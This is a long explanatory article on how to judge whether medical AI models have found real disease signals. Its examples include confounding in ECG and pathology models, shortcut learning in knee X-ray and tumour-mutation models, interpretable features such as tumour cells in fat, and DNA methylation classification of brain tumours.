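Doctors act on diagnoses, and treatment changes patients' outcomes. Suppose that without treatment, 30% of the patients diagnosed by the experts would become ill, along with 10% of those flagged only by the model and 5% of everyone else. If doctors treat all the patients the experts diagnosed and cut their risk to 5%, the records will show a 10% risk in the model-only group and 5% everywhere else. The model will look right and the experts wrong because treatment worked for the patients the experts diagnosed.

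One remedy is to study patients who went without treatment. Wulczyn and colleagues repeated their comparison in 1,327 men with no known treatment after surgery, and the model still had the higher C-index, 0.85 against 0.77. But they knew only about treatment at the hospital in Graz, and untreated patients can differ from treated ones in ways that affect survival. All of the men had also had surgery, which may have cured some of the 181 whom the model moved to a lower risk group. The result could therefore help doctors decide who needs radiotherapy after surgery, but it can't help them choose patients for surgery.

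Drug trials give better evidence because they randomly assign patients to treatment or placebo. Walsh and colleagues cite the placebo group of INBUILD, a trial in progressive lung scarring. In that group, patients with UIP-like scarring from other diseases lost lung function as fast as untreated patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This supports grouping patients by the pattern of their scarring, whatever its cause. However, trials enrol selected patients, and once a drug is known to work, doctors can rarely justify withholding it. Researchers then have to rely on registries, whose treatment records are often poor. A third of the patients in Fermoyle and colleagues' study had been prescribed drugs that slow scarring, but the researchers could not adjust for this because the registry lacked consistent start dates and doses.

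Treating harmless findings can look like curing a disease. Suppose 100 people have dangerous tumours, and 40 die despite treatment. A more sensitive model also finds 300 harmless growths, which doctors treat too. Survival among diagnosed patients rises from 60% to 90%, because 40 of 400 now die, but no additional lives are saved. Researchers can prevent this kind of overdiagnosis from distorting the results by counting deaths among everyone tested, preferably after deciding at random who gets the test. Such a trial takes many people and years, and developers may replace the model before it ends.

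Outcomes also reflect access to care. Patients at a hospital that treats cancer late will die sooner than patients elsewhere with the same tumours, so a model could predict their deaths by recognising the hospital. Poor access also affects the records, because someone who never returns for a second heart scan cannot be diagnosed with weak heart function. Researchers can compare patients within one hospital or adjust for income, but hospital and income are crude measures of the care a person received.

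Counting deaths from any cause avoids most gaps in the records but includes deaths unrelated to the disease, whereas counting only deaths from the disease relies on a doctor's opinion of the cause. Wulczyn and colleagues took the cause from death certificates, and a doctor who knows that a man had a high-grade tumour may be more likely to attribute his death to it. This bias would have favoured the pathologists' grades, so it does not explain the model's advantage.

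The hardest problem is that a model can predict death without identifying a disease. Suppose 20% of people over 70 and 5% of younger people die within two years, whatever their ECGs show. If 80% of flagged patients and 20% of the others are over 70, then 17% of the flagged patients and 8% of the others will die. A model that had learned only to recognise old age would seem to have found a hidden illness. Alrumayh and colleagues found similar death rates, 20% and 10%, among patients with normal scans, so this is a serious possibility.

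Results from other ECG models add to this suspicion. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) lists many models built to diagnose different conditions, including abnormal potassium levels, whose false positives repeatedly had worse outcomes. The review suggests that these people are "previvors", who seem healthy but are predisposed to disease. A simpler explanation is that all the models respond partly to general ill health, though each may have found an early stage of the disease it was built to detect. Some signs of ill health are already known. In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (2025), 63% of the false positives had a pacemaker or a recognised problem with the heart's rhythm or electrical conduction.

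Researchers usually respond by adjusting for age and known illnesses. When Alrumayh and colleagues did this, the hazard ratio among patients with normal scans fell from 2.52 to 1.71. Some, but not all, of the model's apparent predictive value therefore came from information doctors already had. Adjustment accounts only for what researchers have measured. For example, more than a third of these patients were in hospital when scanned, and the listed adjustments do not include this.

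Adjustment can also remove part of the effect being studied. If early heart disease damages the kidneys, adjusting for kidney disease hides part of the effect of heart disease. Similarly, the extent of lung scarring is a result of the disease as well as a measure of its severity, so the UIP categories may still be useful even though they did not predict survival after adjustment.

A more specific outcome than death can help separate a disease from general frailty. A model that detects early heart weakness should predict heart failure more strongly than it predicts death. Among the London patients with normal scans, 13 of the 206 flagged patients and 6 of the 626 others were admitted to hospital with heart failure, a ratio of 6.6, compared with 2.1 for deaths. This is consistent with the model having detected something about the heart, but there were only 19 admissions, and the paper's two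 significance tests for this comparison gave contradictory results (P < 0.001 and P = 0.94).

A hospital that only wants to know whom to watch closely could use a severity score without knowing what it measures. To choose a treatment, doctors need to know whether the patients flagged by the model respond to the same drugs as patients with the established disease. The trials so far have instead measured how screening affects diagnosis. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) describes EAGLE, a randomised trial in which doctors who received the AI's results diagnosed more patients with low ejection fractions within 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews the randomised trials of such screening. A new diagnosis of low ejection fraction is a case on which the model and the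 scan agree. To find out whether people with a positive ECG result and a normal scan have an early form of the same disease, researchers would have to randomly assign some of them to receive the treatment for it.

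## Ruling out shortcuts and finding out what the model has learned

A model that predicts illness well may have recognised a disease, or it may have recognised old age, a hospital or a make of scanner. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a given dataset but is not part of the disease. An image model can use a shortcut if the feature leaves a trace in the image and patients with that feature have the label more or less often than others. Both conditions are easily met. For example, laboratories stain tissue in slightly different shades, and some hospitals treat sicker patients than others.

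Two studies of the same public collection of knee X-rays show how hard it is to rule out shortcuts. The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. One group of researchers used them to argue that radiologists' standard grade misses real causes of pain, and another group used them to predict who avoided beer.

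### A model trained on patients' pain

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not record.

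Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tried to tell these explanations apart by training a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predicted score instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%.

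The model's score explained 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so neither explained most of the variation. But when the researchers put both into one regression, the grade added nothing detectable beyond the score.

They also tested several less interesting explanations for the model's success. In the table, "link to pain" means how many points worse the reported pain was for each extra point of pain the model predicted.

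| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model only has a finer scale | Sort its scores into five classes of the same sizes as the grades | It still explained 15% of the variance and gave the same class as the radiologists only 49% of the time |
| It reweights features that radiologists already record | Adjust for 19 recorded features | Link to pain went from 0.94 to 0.95 |
| It recognises race or social class | Adjust for race, income and education | Link fell from 0.94 to 0.83 |
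| It recognises the recruitment site or the type of patient | Adjust for site, age, sex, weight, smoking and other factors | Link fell from 0.94 to 0.77 |
| It works only at sites it trained on | Train on four sites and test on the fifth, for each site in turn | It explained 13% of the variance on average, against 10% for the grade |
| It responds to marks on the image | Cover small regions one at a time and see how the prediction changes | The area around the knee joint mattered most |

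These checks are unusually thorough, and they make it likely that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade omits. They are less convincing about how much of the racial gap in pain this information explains. Suppose a network measured the damage correctly but added two points to the pain score of every knee that looked like a Black patient's. It would still rank patients correctly within each group, and its scores would still be linked to pain after adjustment for race. But the groups' average scores would be two points further apart, so the network would seem to explain more of the gap than the damage does.

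In an experiment run for another purpose, Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from the training data, so the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, or roughly a fifth. Networks trained on diverse datasets of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers infer that diverse data helped the network learn painful features that are more common in Black patients. That is plausible, but some of the difference could come from recognising race, so a fifth is the safer figure.

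Pierson and colleagues also admit that they could not tell which features of the knee the model used. When a patient had a high score but a low grade, a surgeon would learn only that something in the image predicted pain, not what was causing it.

### A model that predicts beer from a knee

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024; covered in Medical Independent, 2025) trained networks on knee X-rays from the same collection to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans, where guessing would give 0.5. Eating beans isn't thought to change how a knee looks on an X-ray, so the network probably relied on something else in the images that correlated with avoiding them.

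The networks probably relied on facts about the patients and the equipment. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same collection, showed that a network could tell with more than 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an X-ray. The centres' patients also differed in background and outcomes, so recognising the centre would help to predict almost anything about a patient. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that a network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers stopped a network from using one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

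This weakens two of the checks on the pain model. Adjusting for site, age and weight removes only cues that somebody recorded, and Hill and colleagues found that others remain. The heatmap, a picture of which regions affect the prediction, is weaker evidence still. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the refried-bean network produced heatmaps too. A heatmap doesn't show what the network is responding to within a region. A network that used the X-ray machine's contrast settings might also respond most strongly around the joint, where bright bone meets dark cartilage.

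The beer result does not show that the pain model used a shortcut. Knee damage is a known cause of pain, whereas no one has proposed how a knee could reveal whether someone avoids beans. The test on held-out sites is also still good evidence against a shortcut. A network that had only memorised which centres' patients were in more pain could not have used this at a new centre, yet the pain model beat the grade at all five. However, cues such as body fat or bone size look much the same everywhere, so the test would not rule them out. Pierson and colleagues addressed body fat by comparing patients of similar weight for their height, and the model still beat the grade in every weight group.

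Hill and colleagues' study therefore mainly raises the standard of proof. Predicting something from these X-rays with better-than-chance accuracy is so easy that it is hardly evidence of a medical discovery.

### Mutations inferred from the company they keep

Some shortcuts are real features of the disease, but not the one the model is supposed to detect. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict gene mutations and other molecular markers from ordinary tissue slides, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. Hospitals would like such models because they are cheaper and faster than molecular tests.

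Many of these markers occur together. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the cell can no longer repair its DNA properly. A model can score well at predicting BRAF mutations by recognising MSI. This could harm patients, because doctors treat MSI with immunotherapy and BRAF mutations with drugs that block the mutated protein.

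Tumour grade causes the same problem. Suppose a hospital has 500 high-grade tumours, of which 300 carry a mutation, and 500 low-grade tumours, of which 100 do. A model that recognises only grade, and flags every high-grade tumour, catches 75% of the mutated tumours and clears 67% of the others. But it cannot help a doctor who already knows the grade, because it cannot distinguish mutated from unmutated tumours of the same grade. At a second hospital, where 100 of the high-grade tumours and 300 of the low-grade ones carry the mutation, the same model would do worse than chance, catching 25% of the mutated tumours and clearing 33% of the others.

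In replies to the journal's reviewers, Dawood (2026) describes a model for mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. Among high-grade tumours, its AUC was 0.70 in the collection it was trained on and 0.36 in another. Dawood attributes the fall to the mutation being more common in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less common in the second. Grade can't fully explain the fall, because all the tumours compared were high-grade. The model may have relied on finer signs of severity, or there may have been too few patients for a precise estimate.

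The researchers found similar drops with several kinds of model, including one that used features from a network pretrained on 330,000 slides. Training one model to predict all the markers together did not solve the problem. Differences in the patients' backgrounds did not seem to explain the drops either, since among white patients with breast cancer, the AUC for the oestrogen receptor was 0.85 overall but 0.66 for the lowest-grade tumours.

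The models had still learned something besides grade. When the researchers trained separate TP53 models for each grade of breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.84 to about 0.73, which is still well above chance. Separating the grades may also have removed some of the mutation's real signal, because a TP53 mutation may itself raise a tumour's grade. But a hospital already has the grade, so it needs to know what the model adds. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models' accuracy scores were just over 80%, compared with about 75% for grade alone.

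### Five tests and what counts as passing

An evaluator can turn these findings into tests. The exact margins depend on the disease and, like the target, need choosing in advance.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd control targets: train the same network on the same images to predict something they cannot show | The controls score near chance, or far below the diagnosis | A control scores about as well as the diagnosis |
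| Held-out hospitals: test at hospitals that supplied no training data | The model keeps most of its lead over the existing grade at each hospital | The lead disappears, or the model does worse than the grade somewhere |
| Strata: compare only patients with the same grade, hospital, age group or other suspected confounder | The model still predicts the target in every stratum large enough to test | Its predictions fall to chance |
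| Gain over the existing grade: predict the target from the grade alone, then from the grade and the model | Adding the model improves the prediction by the chosen margin | The grade alone does about as well |
| Masking and editing: cover the diseased area, or change only the background | Covering the disease removes the model's accuracy, and changing the background does not affect it | The model works without the diseased area, or its answer changes with the background |

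Failing the control test shows a problem with the dataset, but it doesn't prove that the diagnostic model uses a shortcut. A more precise control is to shuffle the diagnoses among patients of the same hospital, sex and age group, then train a new network on the shuffled labels. Each patient's label then has no connection with that patient's own disease, so the new network's accuracy must come from hospital, sex and age. Only the diagnostic model's accuracy beyond this could come from the disease.

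A held-out hospital is a useful test only if the shortcut fails there. If two hospitals both use a particular scanner for their most serious cases, a model that recognises the scanner will do well at both. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, warns that this makes validation results too optimistic. A model can also do worse at a new hospital without having used a shortcut, perhaps because patients there have milder disease that is harder to detect.

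Averages across hospitals can hide serious failures. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes work by the team of MIT's Marzyeh Ghassemi, who says that the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the patients in a new setting. This is why the table's requirements include results at each hospital.

Comparing a model with a simple baseline is often the easiest test because it requires no new images. *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* (2026) applies this test to mutational signatures, the patterns of DNA damage that tobacco smoke and other causes leave in a tumour. Different cancers tend to have different signatures, so a model could predict them fairly well by recognising the organ. The researchers trained a model on 7,063 tumours of 29 types and compared it with a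 baseline that knew only the tumour type. The model identified the main causes of damage more accurately than the baseline in 19 types. In the other ten, its predictions don't show that it learned anything beyond the tumour type. Even for the 19, the researchers say these results alone can't establish that the model recognises the underlying processes.

Masking can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. *Mask of Truth* tested networks on chest X-rays and photographs of the eye with the medically relevant region covered. Networks trained on whole chest X-rays did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. Some diseases do leave signs outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart, but this result is a reason to doubt that a good score comes from looking at the lungs. One limit of masking is that the outline of the covered area may still reveal the organ's size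 or shape.

The pain model passes the tests of whether it works at held-out sites, works within strata and improves on the existing grade. Its masking check showed that the joint mattered, but did not measure how well the model predicted pain with the joint hidden. Pierson and colleagues report no absurd control, and Hill and colleagues' results suggest that one would have scored above chance. Researchers could still resolve much of the doubt by finding the feature the model uses and asking people to look for it.

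### The fat beside the tumour

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) did this for a model of bowel cancer in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*. They trained a network on slides from patients who had surgery in Graz, Austria. All the patients had stage II or III cancer, which has grown deep into the bowel wall or reached nearby lymph nodes. The training labels recorded how long patients lived and whether they died of the cancer. The researchers gave the network no information about which parts of a slide were important.

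The network predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.70 in 1,239 patients from the same period as the training data and 0.69 in 738 patients from later years. Adding its risk scores to nine facts that doctors already had, such as the patient's age and the tumour's grade and depth, raised the AUC by 0.055 and 0.038 in the two groups. These nine facts explained only 18% of the variation in the risk scores, so the network had to be using something else.

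To find out what the first network had learned, the researchers used a second network built to judge how similar two images are. It turned each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, with similar patches getting similar lists. A computer then sorted the patches into 200 groups. For each patient, the researchers measured how much of the tumour fell into each group and used these amounts to predict the first network's risk score. All 200 groups together explained 73% of the variation in the scores in one test set and 80% in the other. Ten of the groups alone explained about 60%.

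Three pathologists examined and described patches from these ten groups. One group, which the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature, contained small clusters of abnormal tumour cells lying among fat cells. The network gave patches in this group an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest group scored 0.97. Patches in which tumour had entered blood or lymph vessels, a danger sign that pathologists already knew, averaged 1.03.

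The procedure also turned up a possible shortcut. The pathologists described another of the ten groups as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour, and the network associated this group with lower risk. The low-grade tumour may explain the association, but blur itself should not count as evidence of a better prognosis.

The fat feature may have predicted survival only because it showed how deeply a tumour had grown, which doctors already record. Fat surrounds much of the bowel, so a tumour that touches fat may simply be a deeper one. The researchers repeated the analysis using only tumours that had grown to the same recorded depth, and the feature still predicted survival. The amount of it in a patient's slides gave an AUC of 0.66 in the first test set and 0.68 in the second, where it did almost as well as the whole network.

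To check whether people could recognise the feature, the researchers asked five people, two of them pathologists, to judge whether each of 200 patches contained it. The pathologists' answers matched the computer's grouping 87% and 90.5% of the time, and the others' matched it 90% to 95.5% of the time. The non-pathologists' results suggest that recognising the feature takes little medical training.

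*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether pathologists could use the feature to predict survival. Two pathologists learned to identify it and scored the slides of 258 patients from a different hospital, in Italy. After adjustment for stage, patients whose tumours had the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). Where the feature was widespread, the ratio was 1.87. In 90% of cases, the two pathologists agreed on whether it was widespread (kappa 0.69).

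This result is stronger than another test of the network would have been, because a pathologist looking for tumour cells in fat is very unlikely to be influenced by the scanner, image compression or any other trace that only software detects. Once people can score a feature by eye, other researchers can test its value with a microscope, without the network that found it.

Pathologists had independently found much the same thing. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the network's feature with SARIFA, a sign that pathologists had defined as tumour cells touching fat cells with no supporting tissue between them, and finds that the two overlap considerably. In a study of more than 4,000 patients, *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* also finds that tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among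 patients whom a survival model rated high-risk. It is reassuring that people and software reached similar conclusions by different routes, though this makes the network's discovery less novel.

The feature's biological meaning is still uncertain. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that it might reflect obesity, inflammatory bowel disease, fat cells helping the tumour, or an irregular tumour edge. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis, notes that every study it included was retrospective. No one has yet shown that patients do better when doctors use the feature to choose treatment.

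### Turning a model's concepts into words

Sorting patches into groups is useful when researchers don't know what to look for. If they suspect a particular feature matters, they can test for it with concept activation vectors. They collect images with and without the feature, then find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets. If moving an image's numbers slightly in that direction raises the predicted risk, the network is sensitive to the feature.

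*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* used both methods on models that predict hormone receptor status from breast cancer slides. The models had mostly learned associations that pathologists already knew. They also tended to classify mucus-producing tumours as lacking the receptors, although other studies find that most such tumours have them. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few of these tumours. They could notice this probable error only because they had named the group of patches and could compare the model's association with what was known.

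The same paper points out that people tend to see and describe what they already know. If a network responded to an unfamiliar arrangement of cells, a pathologist might describe the familiar one it most resembled. To test a description, researchers can give it to someone who has not seen the patches, ask that person to pick out new examples, and check whether the network responds to them.

In 2026, researchers began to automate the descriptions too. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) turns what a model has learned about a molecular marker into a written hypothesis about the tissue. The results for bowel cancer vary in quality:

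- For a molecular subtype called CMS4, the hypothesis describes dense, scar-like tissue around the tumour. This fits what researchers already know about the subtype, although the model itself was weak (AUC 0.64).
- For BRAF mutations (AUC 0.74), it describes abundant mucus and scattered immune cells among the tumour cells. Pathologists know these as signs of MSI, so the model may have learned the shortcut that Dawood and colleagues warn about.
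- For mutations in the gene APC (AUC 0.80), it describes villi and other structures of the normal small intestine, along with muscle, fat and occasional bacteria. This sounds more like the tissue around a tumour, or a mistake in the description, than an effect of the mutation.

The model with the highest score therefore produced the least believable hypothesis. These descriptions are useful mainly because people can dispute them. For example, a pathologist could check the BRAF hypothesis by looking for mucus and immune cells in tumours that have the BRAF mutation but not MSI.

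### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

One attempt to teach people a machine's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal numbers for concepts that strong human players might not have. For example, they compared positions from AlphaZero's chosen plan with positions from plans it had rejected, and looked for a direction in those numbers that separated the two groups.

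The researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It was novel if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time.

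Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the study shows that people can learn from examples of a concept that nobody has put into words, which is how pathologists learn much of their craft.

Chess also has an advantage over medicine, because AlphaZero's concepts had already helped it win games under fixed rules. In diagnosis, people can learn a concept from a model even if it is worthless. For example, anyone could learn to recognise the lettering that one hospital prints on its X-rays, but they would then be using the same shortcut as the model. Teaching a concept makes it easier to test, but the test still has to use patients' outcomes, as it did for the fat feature.

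### Accepting a concept that nobody can learn

Some concepts may be impossible to teach. A model might combine thousands of faint cues, or respond to differences in shade too small for the eye to see. If it passed all five tests and predicted outcomes at many hospitals, doctors would have to decide whether to use it even though they couldn't learn the concept themselves.

There is a good case for using predictions that no one can explain. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because patients got better. They also rely on measurements that nobody can make by eye, such as the sequence of a gene. Insisting on a feature that people can understand can also reduce accuracy. For stage II patients in the first test set, the fat feature alone had an AUC of 0.645, compared with 0.680 for the whole network. If a prediction would help a patient live longer, withholding it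 because doctors don't understand it seems hard to justify.

The main argument against using a concept nobody understands is that doctors may not know when it will fail. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's input changes with the scanner, the stain and the mix of patients. The TP53 model went from useful to worse than guessing when the patients came from another collection, and a doctor who saw only its output would have had no warning. People who understand a feature can notice when it doesn't apply. For example, a pathologist who knows about the fat feature could disregard tumour cells that the knife had dragged into the fat while cutting the tissue. Understanding a feature also suggests treatments. If fat cells feed the tumour, a drug might interrupt the supply, but an unexplained risk score doesn't give chemists a target.

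The comparison with gene sequencing is weaker than it looks. A laboratory can check a sequencer against DNA whose sequence it already knows, but no such sample exists for a concept defined only by a model's output. Hill says that when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine, "the burden of proof just goes way up", which seems right for a concept that nobody can inspect.

A score that nobody can explain needs strong evidence, but it doesn't have to be banned. A randomised trial can show that patients do better when doctors act on the score. That would justify using it for the same decision, in similar patients, with images made in the same way. It would not show that the score measures a disease, and the hospital would have to test the model again if it bought a new scanner. A new scanner would matter much less for a feature that pathologists can see for themselves.

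## Changing the category, and acting before it has changed

Experts have sometimes revised their own classification because they found a model's so convincing. The clearest example involves brain and spinal cord tumours, which pathologists sort into about 100 types using the World Health Organization's (WHO) classification. Some types are so rare that a specialist may see only a few in a career, and pathologists often disagree about what they see under the microscope. Researchers in Heidelberg, Germany, built a model that classifies these tumours by a chemical pattern on their DNA rather than by their appearance.

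### From marks on DNA to a tumour class

DNA methylation is the attachment of chemical tags, called methyl groups, to particular sites on DNA. The tags help control which genes a cell uses, so different kinds of cell have different patterns of tags. A tumour's pattern combines the pattern of the cell it grew from with changes that arose as it became cancerous. Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018) write in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* that the pattern probably stays fairly stable over the course of the disease.

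Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, collected methylation profiles from 2,801 samples. They began with the pathologists' categories, then had a computer group the tumours by methylation alone. This produced 82 classes of tumour and nine control classes of healthy or inflamed tissue. Only 29 of the tumour classes matched a single WHO type. Another 29 were subgroups of a WHO type, 19 merged WHO types or grades, and five had no WHO counterpart. Because the model used different categories, it was certain to disagree with pathologists in some cases.

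The researchers trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to assign new tumours to these classes. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether methylation at a certain site is above a certain level, and the answers lead to one of the 91 classes. A single tree easily picks up chance patterns in its training data. The researchers grew 10,000 trees, each from a different random sample of tumours and with a random choice of sites at each question, so that the trees would make different mistakes. Every tree then votes on the class of a new tumour.

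The share of trees that vote for a class is not the probability that the tumour belongs to it. A class with only 40% of the votes may still be almost certainly correct if the remaining votes are scattered over the other 90 classes. The researchers therefore fitted a second model to convert votes into a calibrated score, using tumours that the voting trees had not trained on. About 90% of the tumours that score about 0.9 for a class should belong to it. The scores for all 91 classes add up to 1, so doctors can add the scores of closely related classes. A tumour might score only 0.6 for one subtype of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, but 0.93 for all the subtypes together.

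Capper and colleagues required a score of at least 0.9 for a match and otherwise reported "no match". A cut-off of 0.84 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity in their reference samples, and some hospitals use it instead.

When the researchers tested the method on reference samples held out from training, it chose the wrong class or family of related classes only 1.14% of the time. This error rate measures how reliably the method recovers groups that the researchers had formed from methylation data. They had no independent test set, because no other method could diagnose some of the new groups. Finding out whether the new classes were better than the pathologists' diagnoses required examining the cases where the two disagreed.

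### What the disputed tumours turned out to be

Capper and colleagues next ran the classifier alongside ordinary diagnosis in Heidelberg. Four years later, Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues did the same for children across Sweden (*DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, 2022).

| | Heidelberg | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours profiled | 1,104 | 240 |
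| Classifier and pathologist agreed | 838 | 165 |
| Confident disagreement | 139 | 14 |
| Decided for the classifier | 129 | 14 |
| Confident match to healthy or inflamed tissue, set aside | not listed separately | 8 |
| No confident match | 127 | 53 |

In Heidelberg, the pathologists made their first diagnosis without knowing the methylation result. When the two conflicted, they re-examined the tissue and ordered further tests, such as gene sequencing. They changed 129 diagnoses, or 12% of the total, and kept ten because they could not resolve the conflict. In 92 of the 129 cases the tumour's grade also changed, rising in 53 and falling in 39.

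The 12% would probably be lower in an ordinary hospital, because Heidelberg received many rare and difficult cases. Five other centres that had adopted the classifier changed 50 of 401 diagnoses, also 12%, but the rate at individual centres ranged from 6% to 25%. Not every change corrected a mistake. Several reclassified astrocytomas without a mutation in the IDH genes as glioblastomas. Pathologists were already moving towards classifying these tumours that way, because the tumours tend to behave like glioblastomas whatever they look like.

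The Swedish study has a better design. An experienced neuropathologist, Torsten Pietsch, re-evaluated the 14 disputed tumours with stains and molecular tests, without seeing the original report or the classifier's result. His diagnosis matched the classifier's in every case. Two senior oncologists judged that the new diagnosis would have changed the care of 11 of the 14 children.

The fourteen-out-of-fourteen result was less one-sided than it sounds. In six cases the original report had named no specific type, only a description such as "malignant undifferentiated tumour", so there was no specific diagnosis to compare with the classifier's. In two cases, one of them among those six, the classifier's answer was pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma while Pietsch's was epithelioid glioblastoma, a more malignant tumour with a similar methylation profile. The researchers counted both in the classifier's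 favour. In the remaining seven cases, the original report and the classifier gave different specific diagnoses, and the reviewer's matched the classifier's. If the reviewer had been equally likely to match either one, all seven would match the classifier's less than 1% of the time.

Nobody re-read the 165 tumours on which the classifier and the first pathologist agreed, so the study cannot show how often both were wrong.

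Some of the reviewer's decisions had support that did not depend on visual judgement. In one child, the classifier's result led doctors to look for a ROS1 gene fusion, which they found. In another, a tumour at the front of the brain matched medulloblastoma, which normally grows in the cerebellum, at the back. Pietsch's best explanation was that it had spread from a cerebellar tumour too small to detect.

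*Multiomic neuropathology improves diagnostic accuracy in pediatric neuro-oncology* (Sturm, Capper and colleagues, 2023) provided evidence from patients' outcomes. It studied about 1,200 children, mostly in Germany, and the reference pathologists worked without the molecular results. Disagreements that would have changed the recommended treatment affected 5% of all patients but 14% of those whose tumours the pathologists had called high-grade gliomas. In nearly all of these disagreements over high-grade gliomas, the classifier put an aggressive-looking tumour in a lower-grade class. Over a median follow-up of two and a half years, children with such tumours seemed to survive longer than other children diagnosed with high-grade glioma. If the pathologists' grade had been the better guide, survival should have been equally poor in both groups. The researchers call the evidence preliminary,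 and slow-growing tumours can return long after two and a half years.

### How the official classification changed

The 2021 edition of the WHO's tumour classification made methylation part of the definition of some tumours. As *Pediatric brain tumors* explains, it lists methylation profiling as a "desirable" criterion for several types and an "essential" one for a few. One of the few is the newly added high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features, which researchers first noticed as a group of samples with a shared methylation profile. When *High-grade astrocytoma with piloid features (HGAP)* was published in 2021, profiling was the only way to diagnose this tumour, so a pathologist could not identify it with a microscope alone.

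In February 2026, *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, by Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, introduced a version of the classifier with 184 subclasses, trained on 7,495 profiles. Many of the new subclasses came from tumours that the old version could not place. Laboratories around the world had uploaded more than 160,000 profiles to the group's free website, and unclassifiable samples from different countries sometimes resembled one another. The researchers estimate that even at more than 1,200 brain tumours a month, it takes nearly three years to collect ten cases of a typical rare subclass.

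The new version picks the right subclass 95% of the time in held-out reference samples, and most of its errors are between closely related subclasses. Sill and colleagues also report that the old version could confidently classify only 82% of 97,213 tumours that the new one could. This comparison was bound to favour the new version, because the researchers included only tumours that it could confidently classify.

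Sill and colleagues are more careful about what the subclasses mean. Each subclass has a letter from *a*, for a tumour type identical to one in the WHO classification, to *d*, for a group so far seen only as a cluster in the methylation data. Survival differed between the subclasses of several tumours, but the ependymoma survival curves are based on 80 patients in 15 subclasses, four of which have two patients each. They say that the distinction does not yet affect treatment for most of the finer subclasses.

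### Tumours without a class and classes without a tumour

The classifier's most common failure is giving no confident answer, which happened with 12% of the Heidelberg tumours and 21% of those in the study by Sturm and colleagues. This can happen because the sample contains too few tumour cells or because the tumour belongs to a type missing from the classifier's training data.

Patients can wait longer for treatment when a model can't classify their tumours. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, studied 1,481 patients in Hamburg, of whom 69 had tumours with no score above 0.3. Their doctors took a median of 17 days after surgery to decide on a treatment, compared with nine days for patients with scores between 0.3 and 0.84. Among patients with glioblastoma, those with unclassifiable tumours started further treatment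 about ten days later than the others and lived for a median of 12 months, compared with 16 to 18. The delay may not explain the shorter survival, because nearly a quarter of the unclassifiable glioblastomas had come back after earlier radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and patients with recurrent tumours tend to die sooner anyway.

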